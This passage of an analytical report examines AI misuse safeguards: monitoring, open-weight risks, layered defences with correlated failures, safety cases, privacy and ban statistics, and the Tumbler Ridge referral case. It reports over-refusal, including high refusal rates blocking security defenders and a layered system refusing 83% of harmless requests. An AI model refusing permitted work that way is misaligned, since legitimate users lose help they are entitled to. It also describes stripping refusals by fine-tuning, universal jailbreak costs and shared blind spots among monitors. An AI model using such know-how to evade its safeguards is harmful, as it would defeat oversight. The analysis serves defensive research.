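It argues instead that thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI mainly makes their labour cheaper, and each harmful request does limited damage. At $1,000 of damage per request, a provider might be able to tolerate as many as 100,000 harmful requests while keeping losses below $100 million. It could monitor everything with inexpensive models, have people read the most suspicious 0.01%, and introduce identity checks if the estimated damage grew too large.

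The large number of legitimate requests makes even this difficult. Suppose a biology service handles 100,000 requests a day and a general service handles one billion.

| | Biology service | General service |
|---|---|---|
| Share that people read | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Cases per day | 100 | 100,000 |
| Hours of review at ten minutes each | about 17 | about 16,700 |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day | 2 or 3 | about 2,100 |

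The estimate of damage also looks out of date. In 2026, one instruction can start an agent that works for hours, and a model that can exploit unknown flaws gives a hacker more than saved time. A few harmful instructions could therefore do far more than a few thousand dollars of damage. Checking every step an agent takes gives monitors more chances to catch it, but the early steps of an attack often look like ordinary work.

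Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted much of the plan, including identity checks, monitoring and separate levels of access, but have departed from it in two ways. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, starting at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. The defenders whom Anthropic wants to help would have to pay a fivefold price. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

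The more important difference is in what the public models know. In Redwood Research's plan, the public model never learned the dangerous material, so a jailbreak yields little. Fable has the same knowledge as Mythos, so its safety depends on the classifiers that Redwood Research hoped to rely on less. Anthropic's approach keeps the public model more useful, but a classifier failure would be more serious.

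### Why control ends with the download

None of these plans works for a model that people can download, because the developer can't see requests or close accounts. Redwood Research says its measures would not help at all with such models. It suggests that, until society has strong enough defences, developers withhold the files of any model that makes biological weapons much easier to build.

Recalls also fail for downloadable models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Engineers can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a model is harder to trace because someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

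A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but anyone who has the files can remove the refusals with further training, which changes the numbers inside the model that they depend on. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing, which would deter a casual user but not a ransomware gang.

A safeguard can still work after a model is downloaded if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They then tried to restore the knowledge with further training, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens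 of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of what the filter had removed. Even if filtering works in biology, it probably can't do much about hacking, which draws on ordinary programming knowledge.

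### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the gap between the best open-weight models and the best hosted ones range from about three to ten months, depending on the date and the test.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
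| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | about 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | about 8–10 months |

The first three figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI said the average gap in the first months of 2026 was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the larger gap on private tests may be more accurate.

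The best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (Z.ai). The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe lead of six months in hacking. Epoch AI puts the gap at 6–7 months, slightly longer than the committees' five, but either gap is short. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

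Chinese open-weight models have many legitimate users. The House committees found that American start-ups and large companies increasingly use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, used them for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees also found much of this use hard to track.

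The committees worry mostly about dependence on China, but a company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers isn't misusing it. The committees want the United States to build a competitive open-weight model, which might reduce that dependence but wouldn't reduce misuse, since criminals can strip the safeguards from an American model too. Widespread adoption makes the models harder to restrict, because restrictions would also hurt many honest businesses that use them.

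The committees offer South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a freely available Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That account doesn't establish how much the model contributed or whether the attacker ran it privately. If the attacker did run it privately, no provider could have seen the attacker preparing or closed an account to stop the attack.

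### Does control of hosted models buy time?

In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI says the most advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to remain concentrated. It argues for trusted access so that defenders get these abilities first. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI argues that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare" before attackers use them on a large scale.

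Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that Glasswing partners had used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. These discoveries protect users only after maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates. If maintainers fixed 200 of 10,000 flaws a week and attackers got a similar model after 26 weeks, 4,800 flaws would still be open. At 400 a week, maintainers would finish in time. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before users have installed the update. Early access is therefore much more useful if software companies also learn to deliver updates faster.

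The main objection to restricting access is that misuse moves to other models, as it did when the covert virology platform sent its biology requests to more permissive ones. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's family of open-weight models, was among the models that could reproduce the exploit code in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so blocking Fable alone would not have kept that code from anyone.

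How much this matters depends on how many people move and how well the substitute works. Suppose s is the share of harmful attempts that a provider stops, d is the share of those that move to another model, and q is how much harm they do there compared with the original. Then:

Share of harm prevented = s × (1 − dq)

If the provider stops 80% of attempts, three quarters of those move to a substitute, and the substitute is half as effective, the safeguards prevent 50% of the harm. If the substitute is just as effective, they prevent 20%. They prevent no harm only if every blocked attempt moves to a substitute that is just as effective.

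The objection is therefore strongest for ordinary fraud and propaganda. An old open-weight model can translate a greeting or write a fake biography about as well as the newest hosted one, so q is close to 1. The objection is weaker for advanced hacking, where a gap of several months can determine whether an attack works, and for people who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves. Even when the substitute is good, an attacker who switches has to set it up and may make mistakes that investigators can use.

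The usefulness of the delay also depends on what society has to prepare. Software companies can repair many flaws in six months. Developing vaccines, monitoring for new diseases and tightening controls on synthetic DNA are likely to take years. A six-month lead would therefore do little to prepare for an open-weight model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon. For that danger, keeping the knowledge out of downloadable models matters more than a few months' lead.

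## How much protection do the layers give together?

When a model runs only on the provider's computers, an attempt at misuse may have to get past trained refusals, a classifier and a check on the account. If these layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts would let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is 1,000 out of every million attempts.

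This is the usual argument for defence in depth, but people who make it seldom do the calculation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculation also depends on an assumption that is often false.

Suppose 5% of attempts are of a kind that every layer misses, while each layer still stops 90% of attempts overall. About 5% of attempts now get through, fifty times as many as before. If s is the share that every layer misses, m is each layer's overall miss rate and n is the number of layers, then:

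Share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) ÷ (1 − s))ⁿ

The formula assumes that the layers fail independently on all other attempts.

| Number of layers | Gets through if layers are independent | Gets through if all layers miss the same 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

A fourth layer with the same blind spot would add almost no protection here. A much weaker layer that works differently would help more. If it stopped only 60% of the attempts that reached it, including those in the other layers' shared blind spot, it would cut the share of all attempts that get through from 5% to 2%.

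Even a small shared weakness matters. If one attempt in 1,000 were of a kind that every layer misses, three layers would let through about 0.2% of attempts, twice the figure for independent layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, shows that even a fairly small common cause can account for most failures of two combined barriers.

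The 5% can also rise as attackers learn. If a working method spreads until half of all attempts use it, about half of all attempts will succeed, even though the safeguards have not changed.

### Why safeguards fail together

Safety researchers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. The holes in AI safeguards can line up for several reasons.

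Developers may train two layers on similar data. If a model was trained to refuse using the same examples that the classifier was trained to flag, a new kind of jailbreak may get past both. Layers may also depend on the same model. A probe reads the activations of the model it protects, and a provider may use a second copy of that model as a classifier. An input that misleads the model can then mislead its monitors too.

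Buying a classifier from another company may not solve this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

Layers can also fail together because they lack the same information. If neither of two classifiers can determine whether a network's owner has agreed to a break-in test, training them on different data won't help. Checks on the account might help, but someone with a stolen API key can get past several of them at once. Classifiers that read the text still work in that case, so it is useful to combine checks on the text with checks on the user.

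### Measuring how much a second layer adds

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among checks on AI agents. An agent with access to tools can delete a company's database in one step, so developers often check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang compared 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text with several language models that judge whether the action is dangerous. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

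| Combination | Misses of each check alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently. The two judges missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions together as independence would predict.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

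Share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If ρ is 0, the second term disappears and the miss rates multiply. Yang's two judges correspond to a ρ of about 0.43. Adding the second judge cut the misses from 10.5% to 5.2%, but would have cut them to 1.1% if the judges' failures had been uncorrelated.

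Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

In this formula, g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges in the table together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with one judge count as about 2.1.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang took every group of three judges from a panel of four and counted the dangerous actions that a further check caught after all three had missed them. Across the four groups, the fixed rules caught a total of 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. An extra pack of rules reduced the rules' own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that the judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but caught nine that the judges had missed. These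 totals count a case as a miss if a judge passed it to a human. Counting those cases as catches narrows the gap to 31 for the rules and 21 for a fourth judge.

The result supports mixing different kinds of check, but real attackers would probably reduce the benefit. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knows a fixed rule can write an action that doesn't match it. The developers had also tuned the rules on many of the test cases, and the rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases from unfamiliar areas. Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Cases that were hard for all the judges explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method used to calculate it.

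Alotaibi and Ahmed did include attackers who adapted. They tested seven safeguards on two small, old open-weight models. No two safeguards had failures that overlapped clearly less than the failures from two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. One classifier provided most of the protection. It cut the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%, but another type, which used far less computing, still succeeded 19% of the time.

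They also tried to predict the performance of the combined system from tests of each safeguard alone. Wherever the results were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through than predicted. The combined system also refused 83% of harmless requests, against a predicted 60%. Those refusal rates would be intolerable in a commercial product, and such old models are a poor guide to how often attacks on current ones succeed. The study is more useful as evidence that a provider has to test its safeguards together.

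### What official assessments conclude

Official assessments recommend layers but don't estimate how much protection they give. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe four: training the model, controls while people use it, monitoring afterwards, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. They judge that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. However, they report that attacks designed to break each layer can defeat several layers together. They conclude that the measures' overall effectiveness "remains uncertain", partly because researchers have few shared ways to measure how well safeguards work in practice.

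The full report of February 2026 reached a similar view. It defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers", which assumes the layers are independent, the property developers most need to test. It found little evidence of how well risk management works in the real world. It also noted that AI developers' safety policies, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that there is no established procedure for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

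The Frontier Model Forum says in its report on safeguards that its members typically layer several complementary measures, and that testing them one at a time isn't enough. Separate tests make it easier to find which part is weak, but some faults appear only when parts interact, and combined tests can reveal these. Anthropic's bounty programme found such a fault in the software around its classifier.

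In independent tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested by late 2025. However, one took about 40 times as much expert effort as another from six months earlier. Another independent tester's report, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found in July 2026 that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to more than $14,000 across four leading models.

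### Estimating the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after a provider has applied all its safeguards. It depends on the share of attempts that get through, how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do.

A developer can present its estimate in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Once tests suggest that it can, the developer needs to make a control case, arguing that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

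Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. They consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make, and paid testers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how much time each tester spends for each useful answer.
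2. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time whenever a tester in the first group does something that would have led to a ban.
3. Experts estimate how many people would try each year, how long each would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
4. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected model and subtracts the expected harm if the model did not exist.
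5. It compares the difference with a limit set in advance and releases the model only if the difference is below it.

The calculation in the fourth step uses this formula:

Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attempts vary in length. Safeguards change p(t) because an attacker has to spend extra time to get the same help.

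A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the layers work together. Twenty people a year want to build a weapon, and each needs 100 answers from the model. With an unprotected model, the project takes 60 days. Safeguards add half a day per answer, or 50 days. The provider also bans each person ten times, and each ban delays the project by four days, adding another 40. Anyone who finishes the project has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage.

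| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 240 | 1 | $50 million |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 10 | $500 million |
| Model with safeguards | 150 | 2 | $100 million |

The unprotected model adds $450 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $50 million. If the limit is $100 million, the provider can release the protected model.

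But the provider only guessed that two people would persist for 150 days. If the true number is four, the expected harm is $200 million and the model adds $150 million, well over the limit. The safeguards are as good as before, and every measurement of them is still correct.

Most of the inputs in Clymer and colleagues' method are guesses of this sort, although some draw on tests.

| Input | Basis |
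|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured with testers, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to a ban | Partly measured; experts allow for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert estimate based on tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert estimate |
| Number of people who try, and how long they persist | Expert estimate |
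| Damage from a success | Expert estimate |
| Acceptable level of risk | The developer's choice |

Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They suggest choosing cautious values where the truth is unknown, but warn that a developer who does this everywhere will raise false alarms. A useful check, described by the Frontier Model Forum, is to vary each input and see which ones change the result most. In the example above, this would point to how long attackers persist. Better classifier tests can't measure that, but interviews with convicted offenders or records of past plots might help.

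Even a rough model has advantages over a general assurance that the safeguards are strong, because outsiders can see which number they disagree with and the developer has to say how much risk it will accept. Some developers have begun to write down such arguments. For example, the Forum cites a report in which Anthropic explained why it considered the residual risk of releasing Claude 4 low enough.

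The estimate can also suddenly go out of date if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because attempts that seemed independent then succeed together, as with layers that share a blind spot. Clymer and colleagues therefore have testers keep looking for weaknesses after release and require the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, a month was fast enough because the risk crossed the limit three months after every safeguard had failed, the time novices needed to make use of the model's help. That result depends on the invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests or happen quickly.

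### Matching the aim to the harm

Safeguards can stop an attempt, make it harder, or end an operation early. A provider can do badly at one of these and well at another, and which one is enough depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Stopping each attempt | Raising the cost | Ending the operation early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Unrealistic, since most requests look ordinary | Useful, because fraud has to make a profit | The best fit, because losses build up over time |
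| Influence operations | Unrealistic for the same reason | Weak against states, which don't need a profit | Useful before the material finds an audience |
| Cyberattacks | Possible for clearly malicious requests | Useful against amateurs, less so against rich groups | Often too late for the current victim, but protects later ones |
| Biological weapons | Necessary | Useful, because fewer people will persist | Works only before the weapon is ready |

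Late detection can prevent most of the harm from a long fraud. If a ring steals $10,000 a day and plans to continue for 300 days, a ban on day 30 prevents $2.7 million of the $3 million in losses, provided the ring never returns. If it returns ten days after each ban and operates for 30 days before the next one, it will be active about three quarters of the time, and the bans will prevent only about a quarter of the losses. If stricter sign-up checks keep it away for 60 days each time, the bans will prevent about two thirds. To limit fraud, the provider therefore needs both to find the ring and to make it hard for the ring to return.

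Influence operations often build up slowly too. Stopping the Iranian operation with the invented journalists after one month, instead of about 15, would probably have prevented most of its articles. But a single fake recording released on the eve of an election may change votes before anyone investigates it, and closing the account a week later won't change the result. Making misuse more expensive does little against a government that can pay its own staff to write the posts.

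Cyberattacks vary more. Only an automatic block can help a company whose systems an intruder takes over within hours, but a ban the next day could still protect the intruder's other targets. The $14,000 that FAR.AI gave as a minimum cost for the best-protected models would deter someone who hacks for fun. But a ransomware gang that expects to earn millions could easily pay it, and even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case might have the money.

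Nearly all the harm from a biological weapon may come from one release, so a provider that discovers the misuse afterward can prevent little of it. But the preparation can take months, which gives investigators time to find the person before the release. If someone needs 120 days of help and the provider finds them after 45, it may prevent the attack. If a better model cuts the preparation to 30 days, finding them after 45 is too late, even though the provider's detection is as fast as before.

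Defenders also have some advantages in biology. The UK AI Security Institute found that developers had protected their models much better against biological misuse than against most other kinds. Protection can also come from outside the AI company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack among the layers. A supplier's refusal to sell a restricted material to an unknown customer doesn't depend on the model, its training data or its classifiers, so a jailbreak that defeats all three won't help that customer get the material.

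## What does monitoring cost users, and who checks the providers?

Most of an AI provider's safeguards work by examining what users write, so the provider examines the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A chemical supplier, by contrast, can turn away an unknown customer without reading anyone's private messages. The AI provider also decides how much outsiders learn about the results of its monitoring.

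### What providers keep, and who can read it

How long a provider keeps a conversation depends on the product, the customer's contract and whether a classifier has flagged the conversation. Under their 2025 consumer policies, OpenAI and Anthropic would normally erase a deleted chat from their systems within about 30 days, unless they needed it for legal or safety reasons. Anthropic could keep data for up to five years if the user had agreed to let it train models on their conversations. It could keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

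Both companies restrict who can read this material. In 2025 OpenAI let authorised employees and outside contractors bound by confidentiality review business customers' content when investigating abuse. Anthropic limited access to safety staff who needed it to enforce its rules.

Some organisations negotiate an exemption from data storage, which OpenAI calls zero data retention. OpenAI has separate enforcement rules for customers with and without this exemption. Ordinary subscribers can't negotiate one, so the strongest privacy goes to customers with bargaining power.

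### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would tell a friend. Critics of monitoring object that scanning all of this to find a very small number of misusers treats everyone as a suspect. They also worry about the records, which hackers can steal, governments can demand, and the company can later use for new purposes.

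Governments and courts do demand user data from AI providers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) explains that the company handles government requests for the content of conversations, for other account records and for emergency disclosures. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, but the order stayed in force until September. As a result, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted and expected to be gone within a month.

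Providers have three main replies:

- **Automated summaries.** Tools such as Anthropic's Clio reduce how much staff read, though somebody still has to look at an account before banning its owner.
- **Limited human access.** Staff see only what software flags, which is much less intrusive than general reading. But innocent people caught by a false alarm will usually never know that a stranger has read their conversation.
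- **Retention limits.** A company can't leak or hand over what it has deleted, but it can't search it for misuse either, so each gain in privacy costs some detection.

The measures described in these replies reduce the intrusion, but they don't show how large it is. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many reports it makes about child abuse. Alongside those figures, it does not publish how many conversations its staff open, or the share in which they find nothing wrong. Users would learn far more about how intrusive monitoring is from those two figures than from a promise that access is limited, and it is hard to see how publishing them would help an attacker.

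### Defenders who get blocked

Mistakes disproportionately affect security professionals because their ordinary work looks like an attack. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its model for defenders it had vetted.

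When OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* sets the goal that very few users should need to join the programme. If many defenders were still being refused help months later, OpenAI had not yet reached that goal.

A provider can withdraw access even from users it has vetted. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays researchers' reports that the programme had revoked their limited access in August 2026. SentiSense summarises news from elsewhere, so this is weak evidence about how many people lost access or why. The timing would fit a general tightening. OpenAI had just put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold because it could not rule out that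 an unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

Automatic suspension is another possible explanation. OpenAI tells users of its specialised security models that it may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity in their traffic passes set thresholds. Their software then receives an error code instead of an answer. A tester hired to break into a client's network will produce suspicious traffic all week, and a suspension halfway through could leave the test unfinished and a flaw unreported.

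OpenAI's instructions distinguish organisations that attach a separate identifier to each user from those that don't. Without identifiers, OpenAI can't easily tell who sent suspicious requests, so one employee's work can put the whole organisation's access at risk.

Fable 5's launch restrictions on biology put a whole profession in a similar position. The greater danger makes the restrictions easier to defend, but a researcher whose vaccine project stalls loses just as much.

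### Bans, appeals and what they reveal

A ban can harm a user more than a single refused answer, because they can lose their account and the work that depends on it. Anthropic may ban someone for repeatedly breaking its usage rules, breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Banned users can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safety staff then review the case. They can also delete their accounts and export their data, though the violation may limit what they can export. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can also ask for a review.

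Anthropic sometimes warns users before taking other action. It warns companies that use its API based on the level of violations across the whole account, so a company can receive a warning because of what its customers typed.

Anthropic publishes figures on these subjects every six months. The table combines data from the current and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting* and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

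| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less careful as it banned more people, become more willing to admit mistakes, or banned many more people for reasons that are easy to get wrong, such as their apparent location. The published totals don't separate these causes, nor do they separate bans for hacking from bans for signing up in an unsupported country.

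They also do not give an error rate. At least some of the 42,000 users were banned by mistake, and the true number of mistakes is probably higher, because many people never appeal and Anthropic may wrongly reject some who do. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is surely too high, since a fraudster with a thousand automated accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The range between 42,000 and 1.2 million is too wide to judge whether the system is fair.

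Anthropic could cheaply provide a better estimate of how many of its bans are mistaken. It could have staff who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of a few thousand bans, then publish the share they would reverse. The sample would also include people who never appealed.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

The hardest decisions about flagged accounts concern users who may be about to hurt someone. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then six people at a secondary school, five of them children. The attacker also injured about 25 people before dying by suicide.

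Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI confirmed this. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

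People at OpenAI seem to have disagreed about the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact Canadian police, and the leadership decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in this version of events, but its account draws on press reports. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, also note that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month.

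*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. According to Seekyoursounds, OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting, as previously arranged, and did not mention its concerns about the attacker. It asked the province for a police contact the next day.

The ban did little. Once the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. A ban also stops the provider from monitoring someone it has already judged dangerous. Banning a fraud ring at least takes away a tool it was using, but in this case the danger did not depend on the tool.

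O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier, because a user may be dangerous without stating the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help judge difficult cases. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

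She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. If the company loosened its criteria before the attack, as her dates suggest, it could have rechecked accounts it had already banned and might have found this one. The letter contains no promise to re-examine old cases when the criteria change. That seems a serious omission, since such a review would involve only people whom staff had already found worrying enough to ban.

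OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### When should a provider call the police?

OpenAI's old threshold for referring users to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The case for a lower threshold is that a provider sees only part of a person's life. The police may know about earlier violence or guns in the house, and a conversation that falls short of a plan could give them the further evidence they need. A provider that waits for a clear plan is relying on the user to reveal one. The police can also drop a mistaken lead, whereas the harm from a missed threat can't be undone.

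The first argument for a high threshold is that many people write about violence without intending any, including novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. OpenAI argued that too many referrals could cause distress, for example when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. Such visits can also end badly. People who know that a chatbot may report them might stop confiding in it, which would remove a chance to steer them towards help. OpenAI also operates in countries where a referral could put a dissident in prison.

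Suppose a provider's reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers refer 200 accounts to the police, including four that belong to attackers. Under a looser rule, they refer 3,000, including eight that belong to attackers. With the looser rule, they report four more attackers and about 2,800 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or roughly 700 for each extra attacker.

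These numbers are invented, but they show that the right threshold depends partly on how police respond to a report. A chance to stop a school shooting may justify seven hundred quiet checks of police records, but probably not seven hundred visits by armed officers. A lower threshold therefore makes most sense where the provider can send cases to a specialist unit that investigates before visiting anyone, and O'Leary's promise of direct police contacts could help with that. Where no such unit exists, or where the police are a danger, the old threshold is easier to defend.

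Providers have a clearer rule for referring child sexual abuse material than for referring possible threats of violence. US law requires them to report the material to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, once they know of it. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and about 84% came from matching files against known illegal images. Staff rarely have to guess what a known image means, but they have no similar list to help them recognize messages that precede a shooting.

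### What the law requires providers to report

Owen and Hayes used the Tumbler Ridge case to argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. Some reporting duties already exist elsewhere, but legislators wrote them mainly for disasters.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Serious incidents linked to its model: major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious security breaches, deaths, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
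| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (in force since January 2026) | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027) | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new state office | 72 hours |

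California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The risk must also arise in certain ways, such as from a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. Tumbler Ridge was well below that threshold. The EU code would have required a report only after the deaths, and only if the model had contributed to them. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025.

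The EU code does cover some misuse monitoring, because companies that sign it must describe their safeguards against the most serious risks to the AI Office, and these can include monitoring what goes into and out of a model. The Office can ask questions that a journalist can't, but the public sees little of the answers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company meets such duties. It lists four risk areas, which are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and organized fraud against pensioners would be hard to fit into any of them.

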